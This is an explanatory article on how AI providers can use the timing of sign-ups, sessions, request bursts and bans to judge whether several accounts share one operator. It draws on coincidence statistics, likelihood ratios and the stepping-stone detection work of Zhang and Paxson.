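# Timing evidence that several AI accounts have one controller

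## What it means for one operator to control several accounts

Several accounts are under common control when one person, organization or program decides what they do. Timing evidence of this comes from when the accounts act, not what they write. Companies that sell access to AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have a practical reason to want this evidence. They see accounts, not the people behind them, so they limit and ban accounts, and any misuse check that totals suspicious behavior does so separately for each account. An operator with twenty accounts can therefore send up to twenty times as many requests, continue after a ban, and spread a forbidden task so thinly that no single account's record looks unusual.

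An operator with several accounts can use more than one account's limits allow. A rate limit caps the requests or tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write text) that a customer may use in a given span of time, and a spend limit caps the bill. Anthropic's *Rate limits* page sets the spend limit for an organization on its Start tier at $500 a month, so an operator with ten such organizations can spend $5,000 a month. The gain is smaller at first, because Anthropic may hold new organizations below its standard limits until they have built up a history, partly to prevent fraud and abuse, it says. An honest customer can ask for a higher limit, but an operator who wants to avoid notice has a reason to open accounts well before needing them.

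Bans are frequent enough for evasion to matter. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, though the number of people behind them could be far smaller (Anthropic, 2026). In the same period it received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans, or roughly one reversal for every ten appeals. In the previous half-year there was about one for every thirty, with 52,000 appeals and 1,700 reversals. Some bans are therefore mistaken, whatever their grounds, and wrongly linking accounts would spread one such mistake to all of them.

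Anthropic's *Usage Policy* forbids using a new or existing account to get around a ban, giving a banned person access, and creating multiple accounts to avoid detection. Under this wording, whether a second account breaks the rules depends on its purpose, which timing alone cannot establish.

### Accounts, organizations, keys and resellers

The word "account" can refer to several things. On a chat service, an account is one login. On an API (application programming interface, the channel through which programs send requests to a model), the customer is usually an organization, which may have many users. An API key is a secret string that a program sends with each request to identify the customer. Anthropic's *API Keys* documentation lists a creator for each key. A key can also belong to a workspace, which is a subdivision of the organization, and act as a particular user or as a "service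 account", an identity meant for a program.

To get past a limit, an operator needs more of whatever unit the limit applies to. Anthropic sets its limits for the organization, so ten keys inside one organization share the same limits. OpenAI's *Rate limits* guide defines them for the organization and the project, not the user, and Google applies them to the project, not the key. For questions of evasion, the relevant account is the unit that has its own limits and can lose access separately.

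A request over the limit returns the standard web error code 429, usually with the number of seconds to wait. A ban withdraws access altogether, but Anthropic also lists milder sanctions, including warnings, throttling and suspension. A session is a continuous stretch of use. On a website it runs from login to logout, but a program that calls an API never logs in, so an analyst has to define its sessions, for example by starting a new one when a key is used again after at least half an hour of inactivity.

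An account pool is a set of accounts or keys among which one operator distributes requests. The operator may want the combined capacity for itself, or may be a reseller that sells access to a model through the accounts, so that one pool serves many end users. Some resellers have the provider's authorization, but many do not. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied "shadow APIs", which sell access on their own credentials, bypass the provider's regional restrictions and do not document how requests reach the model. They found 17 such services used in 187 academic papers. Individuals without transparent identity information ran 15 of the 17, and 11 ran on OneAPI or similar open-source software, which reduces the work of running a pool by automatically managing keys, routing requests and retrying failed ones. An outsider cannot tell how many accounts such a service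 uses, but a provider sometimes can. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes one network of more than 20,000 accounts.

Contract terms separate a reseller from an ordinary business customer. According to *KeyPooling* (2026), OpenAI's terms prohibit reselling accounts and transferring API keys but let a customer build products on the API for its own end users. A homework app and a reseller can both serve thousands of strangers through one key, and their traffic may look very similar.

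### What a provider can time

The raw material is the event stream, the list of times at which an account did something. For an AI service it can include:

- sign-up, and the creation of each key
- the start and end of each session
- each request
- each refusal, whether for a rate limit or for a ban

The records that companies show their customers give an idea of how precisely providers can time account activity. OpenAI's *Audit Logs* cover logins, logouts, added users and created or deleted keys, all timed in whole seconds, and include a field for the IP address when an action is taken in a logged-in session. The key records in OpenAI's *Admin API Keys* reference give the times of creation and last use, also to the second. The sample record in Anthropic's *List API keys* gives the creation time to the microsecond. A provider also receives every request and issues every refusal itself, so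 it can time both, and its internal logs may well be more precise than anything customers see.

Timestamps in whole seconds are precise enough for comparing sessions that last for hours. They are coarse for bursts, because two requests with the same timestamp may have arrived almost a full second apart, and nobody can recover their order. Microsecond timestamps are less precise than they look, because a request's arrival time includes a network delay that varies from one request to the next. At any resolution, an analyst can study the event stream without reading customers' prompts.

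### Control, coordination and borrowed accounts

Common control is narrower than coordination, which covers any accounts that act in concert, whether they have one controller or many. Mannocci, Mazza and colleagues (2026), in *Detection and Characterization of Coordinated Online Behavior*, a survey of 125 papers on social media, sort cases by how much they are orchestrated. At one end is the botnet, in which one controller commands a large group of automated accounts to act almost simultaneously. The small investors who organized on Reddit in January 2021 to buy GameStop shares had shared goals but no central authority. A viral trend has no organizer, and people simply copy what they see others doing. Only the botnet is under common control, but in all three cases a log can show many accounts acting at nearly the same time.

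Whether accounts are merely coordinated or have one controller determines whom a provider should penalize. Thirty students who work through the same exercise on their own accounts during the same class are coordinated, but if one of them breaks the rules, the provider has no grounds to ban the other twenty-nine. If one person runs all thirty accounts, a violation on one is clearly grounds for banning the rest.

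One account can also have several people behind it. A banned user may borrow a colleague's login, and the event stream then mixes the habits of two people. With a reseller, control is divided. The customers decide when a request goes out and what it contains, while the reseller decides which account carries it. Timing evidence that links two accounts in the reseller's pool correctly indicates a common controller, but it does not show whether any particular end user has done anything wrong.

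### Three explanations for synchrony

When two accounts act at the same moment, they may have the same controller, they may both be reacting to the same outside event, or the timing may be a coincidence.

Some of the outside causes come from the providers. Google resets its daily request quotas at midnight Pacific time. Anthropic restores access at 00:00 UTC on the first of the month to organizations that have reached their monthly spend cap, so unrelated customers with work waiting may all start again at that instant. (Its per-minute limits refill continuously, so they create no such common moment.) Clients whose requests are refused may also all retry at once. To prevent this, OpenAI advises customers to add a small random delay to the waiting time it gives them. Agreement between separate people is another outside cause. A message in a group chat can prompt activity from a dozen accounts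 that have no common controller.

Chance is harder to judge by eye, because busy accounts coincide constantly and a provider with millions of accounts has an enormous number of pairs in which to find a striking match. An analyst needs a null model, which describes how often coincidences would occur if the accounts had no common controller. Mannocci and colleagues complain that research on social platforms still lacks well-defined null models and relies on rules of thumb fitted to each platform and task.

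### Four signals in one log

Four patterns in the event stream can suggest that several accounts have one controller. Sessions on different accounts may start and stop together day after day. The accounts may be active during the same hours and inactive during the same hours. They may send bursts of requests at the same time. A new account or key may also appear soon after the provider bans or limits another. The following invented log, with times in UTC, contains all four patterns.

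| Event | Account A | Account B | Account C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday, session starts | 13:02:10 | 13:02:41 | |
| Monday, burst starts | 15:15:00 (40 requests) | 15:15:04 (38 requests) | |
| Monday, session ends | 21:58:30 | 21:58:52 | |
| Tuesday, session starts | 13:05:12 | 13:05:37 | |
| Tuesday, provider bans account | 18:40:00 | | |
| Tuesday, sign-up and first key | | | 18:52:18 |
| Tuesday, session starts | | | 18:53:02 |
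| Tuesday, session ends | | 21:57:05 | 21:57:31 |
| Wednesday, session starts | | 13:03:20 | 13:03:49 |
| Wednesday, burst starts | | 16:23:41 (41 requests) | 16:23:43 (39 requests) |
| Wednesday, session ends | | 22:01:14 | 22:01:32 |

A and B open their sessions 31 seconds apart on Monday and 25 seconds apart on Tuesday. Account C signs up 12 minutes and 18 seconds after A is banned and takes its place. B and C open their sessions 29 seconds apart on Wednesday. The two bursts begin four seconds apart on Monday and two seconds apart on Wednesday. All the activity falls between about 13:00 and 22:00, which is 9 a.m. to 6 p.m. in New York in summer.

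Each of these patterns is weaker evidence on its own than it looks. Tens of millions of people keep New York office hours, and two colleagues on the same shift might log in and out together. Monday's bursts begin at quarter past the hour, a time people often choose for scheduled jobs, though 16:23:41 is harder to explain that way. The appearance of a new account after the ban is almost no evidence by itself. Anthropic reported 11.4 million bans for half a year, or about 44 a minute, so if they were spread evenly, any new account would have followed some 540 bans in the preceding 12 minutes and 18 seconds. C's arrival is interesting only because C is then active during the same hours as A and at the same times as B.

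The four kinds of evidence overlap, so multiplying their weights together would overstate the case. Accounts that share working hours tend to open and close their sessions at similar times anyway, so counting both the shared hours and the matching sessions at full weight partly counts the same fact twice.

### Where the methods come from

Methods for reading such logs come mostly from outside AI. Investigators of computer break-ins faced a similar problem in the 1990s. An intruder would log in through a chain of compromised machines, so the victim saw only the last one. Encryption could hide what the intruder typed, but each keystroke still passed along the whole chain within moments, so connections that repeatedly went idle and resumed together probably belonged to the same chain. Much the same reasoning applies to accounts, except that nothing has to pass from one account to the next.

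The largest body of work comes from the detection of fraud and fake accounts on social platforms. It grew quickly after 2018, when Facebook introduced the term "coordinated inauthentic behavior" for groups that work together to mislead others about who they are. Mannocci and colleagues collect several working definitions, one of which refers to users who "take the same actions within minutes of one another" and another to a "surprising lack of independence". An action on a social platform usually has a visible target, so two accounts that share the same link within a minute match in both time and target, whereas two accounts that query the same AI model within a minute match in little besides time, because a popular model receives requests from many unrelated users.

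Once someone has found a match between two accounts, forensic statistics can be used to weigh it. The central quantity is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the two accounts share a controller than if they do not.

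## How often unrelated accounts coincide by chance

Two unrelated accounts will sometimes start a session in the same minute. How often this happens depends on how busy the accounts are, how wide the matching window is and how much their working hours overlap. An analyst can use this rate to calculate the probability of the evidence if the accounts have different controllers, which is one of the two probabilities in the likelihood ratio.

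### The expected number of coincidences

Say that account 1 starts n₁ sessions and account 2 starts n₂ sessions in a period of length T, and that two starts count as a coincidence if they are at most w apart. Each start on account 1 then has a stretch of time around it, from w before to w after, in which a start on account 2 would match. This stretch is 2w long. If account 2's starts fall at random in the period, each has a probability of 2w/T of landing in it, so on average n₂ × 2w/T of them do. Adding this up over all n₁ starts gives

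expected coincidences = n₁ × n₂ × 2w / T

Niehof and Morley (2012) derive the same formula in *Determining the significance of associations between two series of discrete events*. It assumes that one of the two streams is a Poisson process, meaning that its events occur independently and at a constant average rate. The other stream can follow any pattern. They tested the formula on artificial data in which one stream tended to follow the other by 20 minutes. It predicted 166 chance coincidences, and about 162 remained when they shifted one stream far enough that the built-in connection no longer contributed.

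If two accounts each start 20 sessions a week and w is one minute, the formula gives 20 × 20 × 2 / 10,080, or about 0.08 expected coincidences a week, because a week has 10,080 minutes. The number of coincidences between two such accounts roughly follows the Poisson distribution. If the expected number is m, the probability of three or more is 1 − e^(−m) × (1 + m + m²/2). For these accounts, that is about 0.00008, or one pair in 13,000.

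However, few people start sessions at four in the morning. If both accounts are active only during the same 40 working hours, T falls to 2,400 minutes and the expected number rises to 0.33. The probability of three or more is then about 0.005, or one pair in 200. A roughly fourfold increase in the expected number raises this probability about sixtyfold because, for small m, the probability grows roughly with the cube of m. A modest error in the assumed active hours therefore causes a large error in the estimated strength of a match.

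Programs that call an API can send far more requests than this. If two unrelated accounts each send 2,000 requests a week at random times, about 794 pairs of requests, one from each account, will fall within a minute of each other that week. A raw count of matches is therefore only meaningful when compared with the number expected by chance for that pair of accounts.

### Null models that keep each account's hours

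Even the 40-hour calculation underestimates how often unrelated accounts coincide, because people do not start sessions evenly through the working day. Suppose each account starts one session at a random moment in the first ten minutes of each of five working days, and its other 15 sessions at random in the remaining hours. An unrelated pair would then have, on average, about 0.95 coincidences in those first ten minutes and another 0.19 in the rest of the week. About 9 percent of unrelated pairs would have three or more coincidences.

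If an analyst knows how many sessions each account usually starts in each hour of the week, they can apply the formula to each hour separately and add up the results, using shorter slots where starts cluster. Alternatively, they can build the null model from the logs by removing any real connection between the two accounts while preserving each account's usual pattern of activity.

The simplest way to estimate the chance level is to shift one account's stream in time and count the coincidences again, as Niehof and Morley did. For accounts, the shift should be a whole number of weeks. A shift of five hours would compare one account's mornings with the other's afternoons, and the chance level would come out too low. But eight weeks of logs allow only seven whole-week shifts. Shuffling gives many more versions. The analyst leaves account 1 unchanged and either puts account 2's eight weeks in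 random order, which has 40,320 possibilities, or swaps account 2's Mondays with each other, its Tuesdays with each other, and so on. Each day keeps its own sessions and breaks.

Resampling goes further by moving the sessions themselves. In *Quantifying the Association Between Discrete Event Time Series*, Galbraith (2018) holds one stream fixed and gives every session in the other a new start time, moving the session's events with it. He draws the new times from a probability distribution. If that distribution reflects the account's usual hours, the null model keeps the daily profile, but a flat distribution would scatter sessions through the night and repeat the error of the whole-week calculation. None of these methods allows for an outside event on a particular day, such as an outage, that brings both accounts back at once.

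Moving whole sessions instead of single requests prevents one overlap between bursts from being treated as many independent matches. On Monday in the invented log of accounts A, B and C, A sent a burst of 40 requests, and B sent a burst of 38 that began four seconds later. If both bursts fit within a minute, they produce 40 × 38 = 1,520 coincidences. A null model that scattered the requests independently would make these look like overwhelming evidence, even though they all come from one overlap.

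Niehof and Morley measured a related error in artificial data, where one series of events was widely spaced and the other clustered. They used the bootstrap, which repeatedly draws a random sample from the observed events, with repeats allowed, to estimate how much the number of coincidences could vary. When only chance is at work, a 95 percent confidence interval should contain the chance level about 95 percent of the time. Intervals from the widely spaced series contained it 98 percent of the time, but intervals from the clustered series contained it only 82 percent of the time. Resampling neighboring coincidences together in blocks gave 92 percent. Clustered events carry less information than the same number of independent events, so treating each as separate evidence makes the analyst too confident.

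### Five billion pairs

The calculation so far covers one pair of accounts that somebody had a reason to compare. A provider that compares every account with every other would check about 5 billion pairs among 100,000 accounts. If each account started 20 sessions a week, the following numbers of unrelated pairs would look connected by chance in a single week.

| Coincidences required | False pairs if starts fall anywhere in the week | False pairs if starts fall in the same 40 hours |
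|---|---|---|
| 3 or more | 400,000 | 24 million |
| 5 or more | 120 | 130,000 |
| 7 or more | 0.02 | 340 |
| 10 or more | less than 0.001 | 0.02 |

An analyst who relied on the first column would require seven coincidences to link two accounts and expect almost no false links. If the accounts kept the same working hours, this rule would link 340 unrelated pairs.

The general problem is multiple comparisons. Niehof and Morley warn that 20 tests at 95 percent confidence will normally turn up a "significant" result by chance. If the tests are independent, the probability of at least one such result is 64 percent. The standard remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the acceptable error rate by the number of comparisons. Keeping the chance of any false link among 5 billion pairs below 5 percent requires a test that an unrelated pair has only a one in 100 billion chance of passing. If the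 accounts share working hours, a pair needs ten coincidences to pass. An operator who always opens two accounts together would produce about 20 and still be detected, but one who does so a quarter of the time would usually be missed. A less strict remedy limits the false discovery rate, the share of flagged pairs that are wrong. It allows some mistakes but finds more operators.

Making fewer comparisons also lowers the chance of a false link. If the provider compares one banned account with the 99,999 others, seven coincidences are enough to keep that chance below 5 percent. But each extra matching window or event type the analyst tries adds comparisons. Niehof and Morley advise anyone who picks the window by looking at the data to test the result on different data.

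A second week of logs should rule out most false pairs, but only if the null model is right for each pair. In that case, of the 24 million false pairs with three or more coincidences, only about 116,000 should have three or more again the following week, and about 560 the week after that. But two strangers who both open a session at nine every morning will keep matching because of their schedules, and more data will make them look more connected.

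With a thousand shuffles, an analyst cannot show that a match is much rarer than one in a thousand. Showing directly that it is as rare as one in 100 billion would take more than 100 billion shuffles for each pair. In practice, the analyst has to use a formula for the extreme probabilities and shuffle a sample of pairs to check that the formula is roughly right.

### From coincidences to a likelihood ratio

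Evidence that is improbable under the null model favors common control only if it would be more probable with one operator running both accounts. That probability depends on how the operator works. Suppose two accounts with shared working hours coincide exactly three times in a week. The probability of this is about 0.0044 if the accounts are unrelated, and a little over 0.2 if one operator opens a tenth of the sessions on both accounts together and the rest independently, so the likelihood ratio is about 50. If the operator always opened both accounts together, three coincidences would be far too few, and the same evidence would count heavily against common control.

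Without data on real operators, the first number in this ratio is a guess. Galbraith, Smyth and Stern (2020), in *Quantifying the association between discrete event time series*, estimate it from pairs of event streams whose source is known. They first reduce each pair to a score, a single number for how closely the two streams go together. Galbraith, Smyth and Stern's 2018 poster of the same title defines four:

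- The mean gap is the average time from each event in the shorter stream to the nearest event in the longer one, in either direction.
- The median gap is the middle value of those same times.
- The mingling index takes each event's nearest neighbors in time and gives the average fraction that belong to the other stream.
- The coefficient of segregation asks how often an event and its nearest neighbor belong to different streams, and divides this by how often they would if the labels were independent. The coefficient is 1 minus that quotient. It is 1 when neighbors always belong to the same stream, about 0 when the labels are independent, and negative when the streams alternate.

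The invented log shows why the gap is measured from the shorter stream to the longer. Account A started two sessions before its ban, 31 and 25 seconds away from B's, so the mean gap from A to B is 28 seconds. Measuring from B to A adds B's Wednesday session, which started almost 24 hours after A's last one. This raises the mean to about eight hours, although the median is still 31 seconds.

An analyst who has scores for many pairs of known source draws two smooth curves of those scores, one for same-source pairs and one for different-source pairs. The score-based likelihood ratio is the height of the first curve divided by the height of the second, both measured at the observed score. If a mean gap near 28 seconds is 40 times as common among same-source pairs as among different-source pairs, the ratio for that gap is 40.

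When an investigator has only one pair of streams, and so has no such curves, Galbraith and his colleagues calculate a coincidental match probability, which is the probability that two streams from different sources would score closer than the observed pair. They estimate it by resampling one stream's sessions many times and counting how often the artificial pair scores closer than the real one. The calculation uses only the null model and includes no information about how operators behave.

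### How well the method separated people

The team tested these methods on browser logs from students at the University of California, Irvine. They split each student's browsing into two streams, visits to Facebook and visits to everything else. A same-source pair consists of both streams from one student, and a different-source pair combines one student's Facebook visits with another student's non-Facebook visits.

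In *Analyzing User-Event Data Using Score-based Likelihood Ratios with Marked Point Processes*, Galbraith (2017) analyzed seven days of data from 28 students, each with at least 50 events of each kind, which gave 28 same-source pairs and 756 different-source pairs. To judge a pair, he estimated the two curves without data from the people in it. The ratio based on segregation exceeded 1, favoring a common source, for 26 of the same-source pairs and wrongly for 12 of the different-source pairs. The ratio based on mingling exceeded 1 for 21 and 46 pairs, respectively. Requiring both ratios to exceed 1 kept 21 of the same-source pairs and eliminated every false match. But even if the 756 pairs were independent, zero errors among them would be compatible with a true error rate of up to 0.4 percent, or 20 million false links among 5 billion pairs.

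The 2018 test used 55 students from the same study and added the two gap scores. Galbraith gives these rates:

| Score and rule | Same-source pairs flagged | Different-source pairs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Mingling, ratio above 1 | 85.5% | 11.6% |
| Segregation, ratio above 1 | 94.5% | 3.1% |
| Median gap, ratio above 1 | 96.4% | 8.5% |
| Mean gap, ratio above 1 | 96.4% | 2.9% |
| Median gap, coincidental match probability below 0.1% | 100% | 1.5% |
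| Mean gap, coincidental match probability below 0.1% | 98.2% | 0.2% |

The last two rows also test the null model. If resampling reproduced the behavior of unrelated accounts perfectly, a threshold of 0.1 percent would flag 0.1 percent of different-source pairs. It flagged 0.2 percent with the mean gap, but with the median gap it flagged fifteen times as many as it should have. At a threshold of 5 percent, the figures were 3.6 and 17.6 percent respectively. Depending on the score, a coincidental match probability can look like an exact error rate and still be badly wrong. This is a good reason to check it against real pairs of unrelated accounts where a provider has them.

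The simulations used 10,000 independent pairs of streams and 10,000 associated pairs for each combination of settings. In the associated pairs, the second stream copied some of the first stream's events with a random time error. Detection depended most on the number of events in the shorter stream and the ratio of the usual interval between events to the time error. With a 30-second error, an association is easy to detect between sessions that are two hours apart but practically impossible to detect between requests that are ten seconds apart.

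Galbraith and his colleagues prefer the score-based ratio when population data exist, because it works better for weakly associated pairs. Without such data, they recommend the coincidental match probability. CSAFE, a forensic statistics center in the United States, cautioned in its 2020 summary of the research that both methods need more extensive testing before forensic examiners use them.

### One person's browsing is not two accounts

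The Irvine data probably make the problem look easier than it is for an AI provider. A student visits Facebook and other sites on the same computer, often within a few minutes. Some of these visits may even cause others, since clicking a link on Facebook opens another site a moment later. But someone who controls two AI accounts might use the first until it reaches its limit and then switch to the second, so that the two are never active together. The mean gap would then be long, and the method would count it as evidence of different people. Galbraith lists such exclusion patterns as a subject for future work.

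The different-source pairs are also easier to tell apart than many that a provider would meet. They came from students browsing the web. Scheduled programs that all start on the hour, or customers whose requests pass through one reseller, would be harder to distinguish. The study also included only students with at least 50 events of each kind, which left out 69 of the 124 whose computers it logged. A new account with six sessions has much less to compare. The 98.2 percent is therefore best read as what timing can achieve when one person uses two services side by side. This research has no comparable figure for pairs of AI accounts.

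### The dispute over scores

A score discards most of the information in the logs, and forensic statisticians disagree about whether a ratio of scores still measures the weight of the evidence. Neumann and Ausdemore (2019), in *Defence Against the Modern Arts*, argue that it does not. Their main objection is that a score measures how similar two things are but not how rare the shared feature is. A blood type shared by a suspect and a bloodstain is much stronger evidence if it is AB negative, which less than 1 percent of people have, than if it is O positive, which about 40 percent have. A score for "same type" would be identical. The mean gap has the same defect. Two accounts that repeatedly start 20 seconds apart at 3:40 a.m. on Sundays are much more suspicious than two that do so at 9 a.m. on weekdays, but their score is the same.

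Neumann and Ausdemore also separate two questions that are easy to confuse. The first is whether two traces have the same unknown source, as when an analyst tries to link two accounts whose owners are both unknown. The second is whether a trace came from a particular known source, such as whether a new account belongs to a banned operator whose habits are on record. In their simulations, answers to the first question tended to overstate the evidence on the second, and some supported the wrong conclusion. They also show that another type of score-based ratio, built around one suspect's data, can favor suspect B when the analyst builds it around suspect A's data, and A when it is built around B's.

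Garton, Ommen and Carriquiry (2020), in *Score-based likelihood ratios to evaluate forensic pattern evidence*, acknowledge that a score-based likelihood ratio can differ enormously from the true one, but argue that harmful disagreements are improbable. In one simple example, the true ratio is about 3 × 10¹⁹ times the score-based ratio. If two items have the same source, there is at least a 90 percent probability that the true ratio is at least a tenth of the score-based ratio. If they have different sources, there is at least a 90 percent probability that the true ratio is at most ten times the score-based ratio. On average, the score-based ratio is closer to 1 than the true ratio, so it tends to understate the evidence.

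This defense is weaker for account linking than for a fingerprint in court. The proofs assume that the question is about a known source, and Garton and colleagues say that one of their assumptions is unreasonable when the common source is unknown. The proofs also don't rule out a large score-based ratio for a pair with different sources. Garton and colleagues reply that an examiner can measure how often this happens and confirm that it is rare, but that is much less reassuring when comparing 5 billion pairs than when considering one suspect.

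Some evidence suggests that a score-based likelihood ratio distinguishes same-source from different-source pairs less well than a direct one. Galbraith (2020), in *Statistical Methods for the Forensic Analysis of User-Event Data*, calculated both for the locations of Twitter posts. In Orange County, California, the direct ratio ranked a random same-source pair above a random different-source pair 84.5 percent of the time, compared with 78.3 percent for the score-based ratio. In New York the figures were 76.8 and 68.5 percent. The data were locations rather than times, but the loss is of the kind that Neumann and Ausdemore would predict.

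Neumann and Ausdemore concede that scores may have merit for making decisions. This suggests that a provider can set a threshold, measure how often known same-source and different-source pairs pass it, and divide the first rate by the second, rather than take a score-based ratio of 5,000 literally. In the Irvine data, 96.4 percent of same-source pairs and 2.9 percent of different-source pairs have a ratio above 1 when the score is the mean gap, which gives about 33. For a coincidental match probability below 0.1 percent, the rates are 98.2 and 0.2 percent, which gives about 490.

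### Prior odds and posterior odds

A likelihood ratio says how far the evidence should move an opinion, so the result also depends on where the opinion started:

posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds

Suppose that among the 100,000 accounts there are 5,000 operators with two accounts each, and everyone else has one. Then 5,000 of the 5 billion pairs share a controller, and the prior odds that a random pair does are one to a million. A likelihood ratio of 490 raises those odds to about one to 2,000, so the pair is still almost certainly unrelated. On a verbal scale that Garton and colleagues quote, a ratio above 10,000 is "very strong" evidence, but a ratio of 10,000 would raise the odds for this pair to only one to 100. Odds of 100 to one in favor of a shared controller would require a ratio of 100 million.

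The rule of three coincidences fails for the same reason. Even if it caught all 5,000 true pairs, it would also flag 24 million false ones, so only about one flagged pair in 4,800 would be right. The 0.005 in the earlier example is the probability that an innocent pair gets flagged, though it is often misread as the probability that a flagged pair is innocent.

The odds are very different when other evidence has already narrowed the search. Suppose payment records leave 50 accounts, exactly one of which belongs to an operator the provider has just banned. The prior odds for each account are one to 49, and a likelihood ratio of 490 raises them to ten to one, or a probability of about 91 percent. That figure is uncertain because the false-positive rate of 0.2 percent comes from only about six mistaken pairs. If the true rate were 0.4 percent, the odds would be five to one and the probability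 about 83 percent.

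## Sessions that start and stop together, or take turns

To count matching sessions, an analyst needs rules for where a session begins and ends and for how many matches are enough. Computer security researchers had to set both rules to trace intruders who log in through a chain of intermediate machines, called stepping stones. *Detecting Stepping Stones* (Zhang and Paxson, 2000) describes an algorithm that looks for two network connections carrying the same person's activity, one into a stepping stone and one out of it. The algorithm uses only the timing of the traffic, so it also works when the contents are encrypted.

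### Zhang and Paxson's algorithm

A monitor on the link between an organization and the rest of the internet notes when each packet of data passes. The algorithm then has three steps:

1. Divide each connection into ON and OFF periods. An OFF period begins when the connection has carried no new data for half a second, and it ends with the next packet that carries data.
2. Compare the times at which OFF periods end on two connections. Two ends count as a coincidence if they are at most 80 milliseconds apart.
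3. Divide the number of coincidences by the number of OFF periods on whichever connection has fewer. Flag the pair if the result is at least 0.3.

Half a second is long enough because people type unevenly. About a quarter of keystrokes come at least half a second after the previous one, and 15 percent at least a full second after, so even a short login contains many pauses. Dividing by the smaller number of OFF periods makes it possible to link a long connection with a short one. An intruder might stay connected to a stepping stone all day but use it to reach the target for only ten minutes. Most pauses on the long connection would then have no counterpart on the short one, and dividing by the larger number would hide the match.

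The algorithm compares when activity starts and ignores when it stops. A keystroke appears on both connections almost at once, but if the intruder's command produces a long page of output, the slower connection stays active longer. Comparing only start times also saves work, because the monitor needs to examine a connection only when it becomes active after a pause.

This basic version links too many unrelated connections, so Zhang and Paxson added two refinements. First, the algorithm rejects pairs whose order changes, because data traveling in a given direction always reaches one connection of a true pair before the other. Second, it requires at least two consecutive coincidences if both connections touch the same stepping stone, and at least four if there are further computers between them. Very long connections eventually produce such runs by chance, so the consecutive coincidences must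 also amount to at least 2 percent of the OFF periods on the connection with fewer, or 4 percent if there are further computers in between.

### Few errors, but many innocent chains

Zhang and Paxson tested the algorithm on logins recorded at two institutions. To find out which connections belonged together, they searched the unencrypted text for lines that appeared exactly twice in the whole recording, picked out pairs of connections that shared several such lines, and read those pairs.

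One day of traffic at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory contained 3,831 connections and 23 true pairs. The algorithm found 21 of them with no false positives, and the two it missed lasted only 15 and 34 seconds. At the University of California, Berkeley, 5.5 hours of traffic contained 7,319 connections, and the text search found 47 pairs. The algorithm missed five of these but flagged 32 others. Zhang and Paxson read those 32 and found that all were real. The algorithm may have missed more than five, because at Berkeley they read only pairs with at least five lines in common.

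The requirement for consecutive coincidences greatly reduced the number of errors. These are the results on the Berkeley traffic for pairs with further computers in between:

| Consecutive coincidences required | False positives | Missed pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,486 | 0 |
| 2 | 134 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 0 | 1 |
| 16 | 0 | 5 |

Zhang and Paxson tried 75 combinations of settings on this same traffic, so the perfect result in the third row partly reflects that tuning. They do report comparable performance on other recordings. They also assumed that the intruder was not trying to evade the algorithm, and a deliberate lag of more than 80 milliseconds would defeat these settings.

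Berkeley had more than 100 stepping stones a day, virtually all of them legitimate. This surprised Zhang and Paxson, who had expected a stepping stone to mean, with high probability, an intruder. Some people outside the university went through an internal machine because the one they wanted to reach trusted only internal machines. One user regularly logged in from Berkeley to a site in Asia and from there back to Berkeley. Zhang and Paxson concluded that a site also needs a policy for separating permitted stepping stones from suspicious ones.

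One of their early false positives involved two login sessions on the same machine that had different user names but clearly belonged to the same person. Both were running a mail program that had begun to send a small chunk of data about once a second. The two rhythms drifted in and out of step, and the algorithm flagged the sessions as a chain until the rule on consecutive coincidences eliminated them. The match was still poor evidence that the user names had a common controller, because two strangers running the same mail program could have produced it.

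In *Inter-Packet Delay Based Correlation for Tracing Encrypted Connections Through Stepping Stones*, Wang, Reeves and Wu object that the method needs precise, synchronized timestamps, which makes it hard to compare measurements from different parts of a network. They add that the calculation covers the whole of both connections, so it suits only investigations after an attack. Neither objection is very serious for an AI provider, because session start times need to be accurate only to within seconds, and an investigation of linked accounts can often wait for several days of logs.

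### Matching the sessions of two accounts

An analyst can apply the algorithm to accounts by treating each session as an ON period and using a much wider matching window, such as one minute. In the invented log of accounts A, B and C, A starts two sessions and B starts three. Both of A's starts are within a minute of one of B's, so the ratio is 2/2, or 1, the highest possible score. But an account with a single session would reach that score after one chance match, so the requirement for consecutive coincidences matters even more for accounts than for network connections, which contain many more pauses.

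Suppose two unrelated accounts each start 20 sessions at random times in the same 40 working hours. Each start on one account has about a one in 60 chance of falling within a minute of a start on the other. The chance that four starts in a row match this closely is about one in 800,000. If a rule linked accounts whenever this happened, it would produce about 6,000 false links among 100,000 accounts, which form 5 billion pairs. A rule that accepted any five matches, consecutive or not, would produce 130,000. If the four-match rule also required the same account to start first each time, about 800 false links would remain.

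Looking for runs of matching sessions also helps avoid linking strangers who both log in at nine every morning, because their later sessions will usually break the run. It doesn't help if each of them has only one session a day.

In the log, A is ahead of B at all four events they share: the start, the burst and the end on Monday, and the start on Tuesday. If either order were equally likely each time, there would be a one in eight chance of the same account coming first all four times. An operator who always opens browser windows in the same order would produce this pattern, as would a script that works through a list of accounts. But two colleagues would also produce it if one always arrived slightly earlier. A changing order is not strong evidence against common control, because a script can start all its accounts in parallel, and small network delays can then determine the order.

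If two accounts resume within a minute of each other after nine days of silence, the timing is harder to attribute to chance than if they had both resumed after a lunch break, unless there was a holiday or an outage.

### Where a session begins and ends

All these counts depend on how the analyst defines a session. Ending a session after a set idle time works both for people who stay logged in for weeks and for programs that call an API, but the threshold has to be much longer than Zhang and Paxson's half second. *User Session Identification Based on Strong Regularities in Inter-activity Time* (Halfaker, Keyes and colleagues, 2014) reports similar rhythms in video gaming, search, page views and volunteer contributions, and suggests a threshold of about one hour. *On Quitting* (2017), a study of online game play, uses two hours but notes that a different threshold would affect only a few sessions.

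The threshold can still matter for a particular account. If an account sends requests at 13:02, 13:40 and 14:30, it has three sessions with a half-hour threshold but only one with a one-hour threshold. Doubling the number of session starts on both accounts quadruples the expected number of chance matches, so the analysis is worth repeating with a second threshold to see whether the match holds.

The choice of threshold affects scripts more than it affects people. A script that runs for three minutes every hour has 24 sessions a day with a half-hour threshold, but one continuous session with a one-hour threshold.

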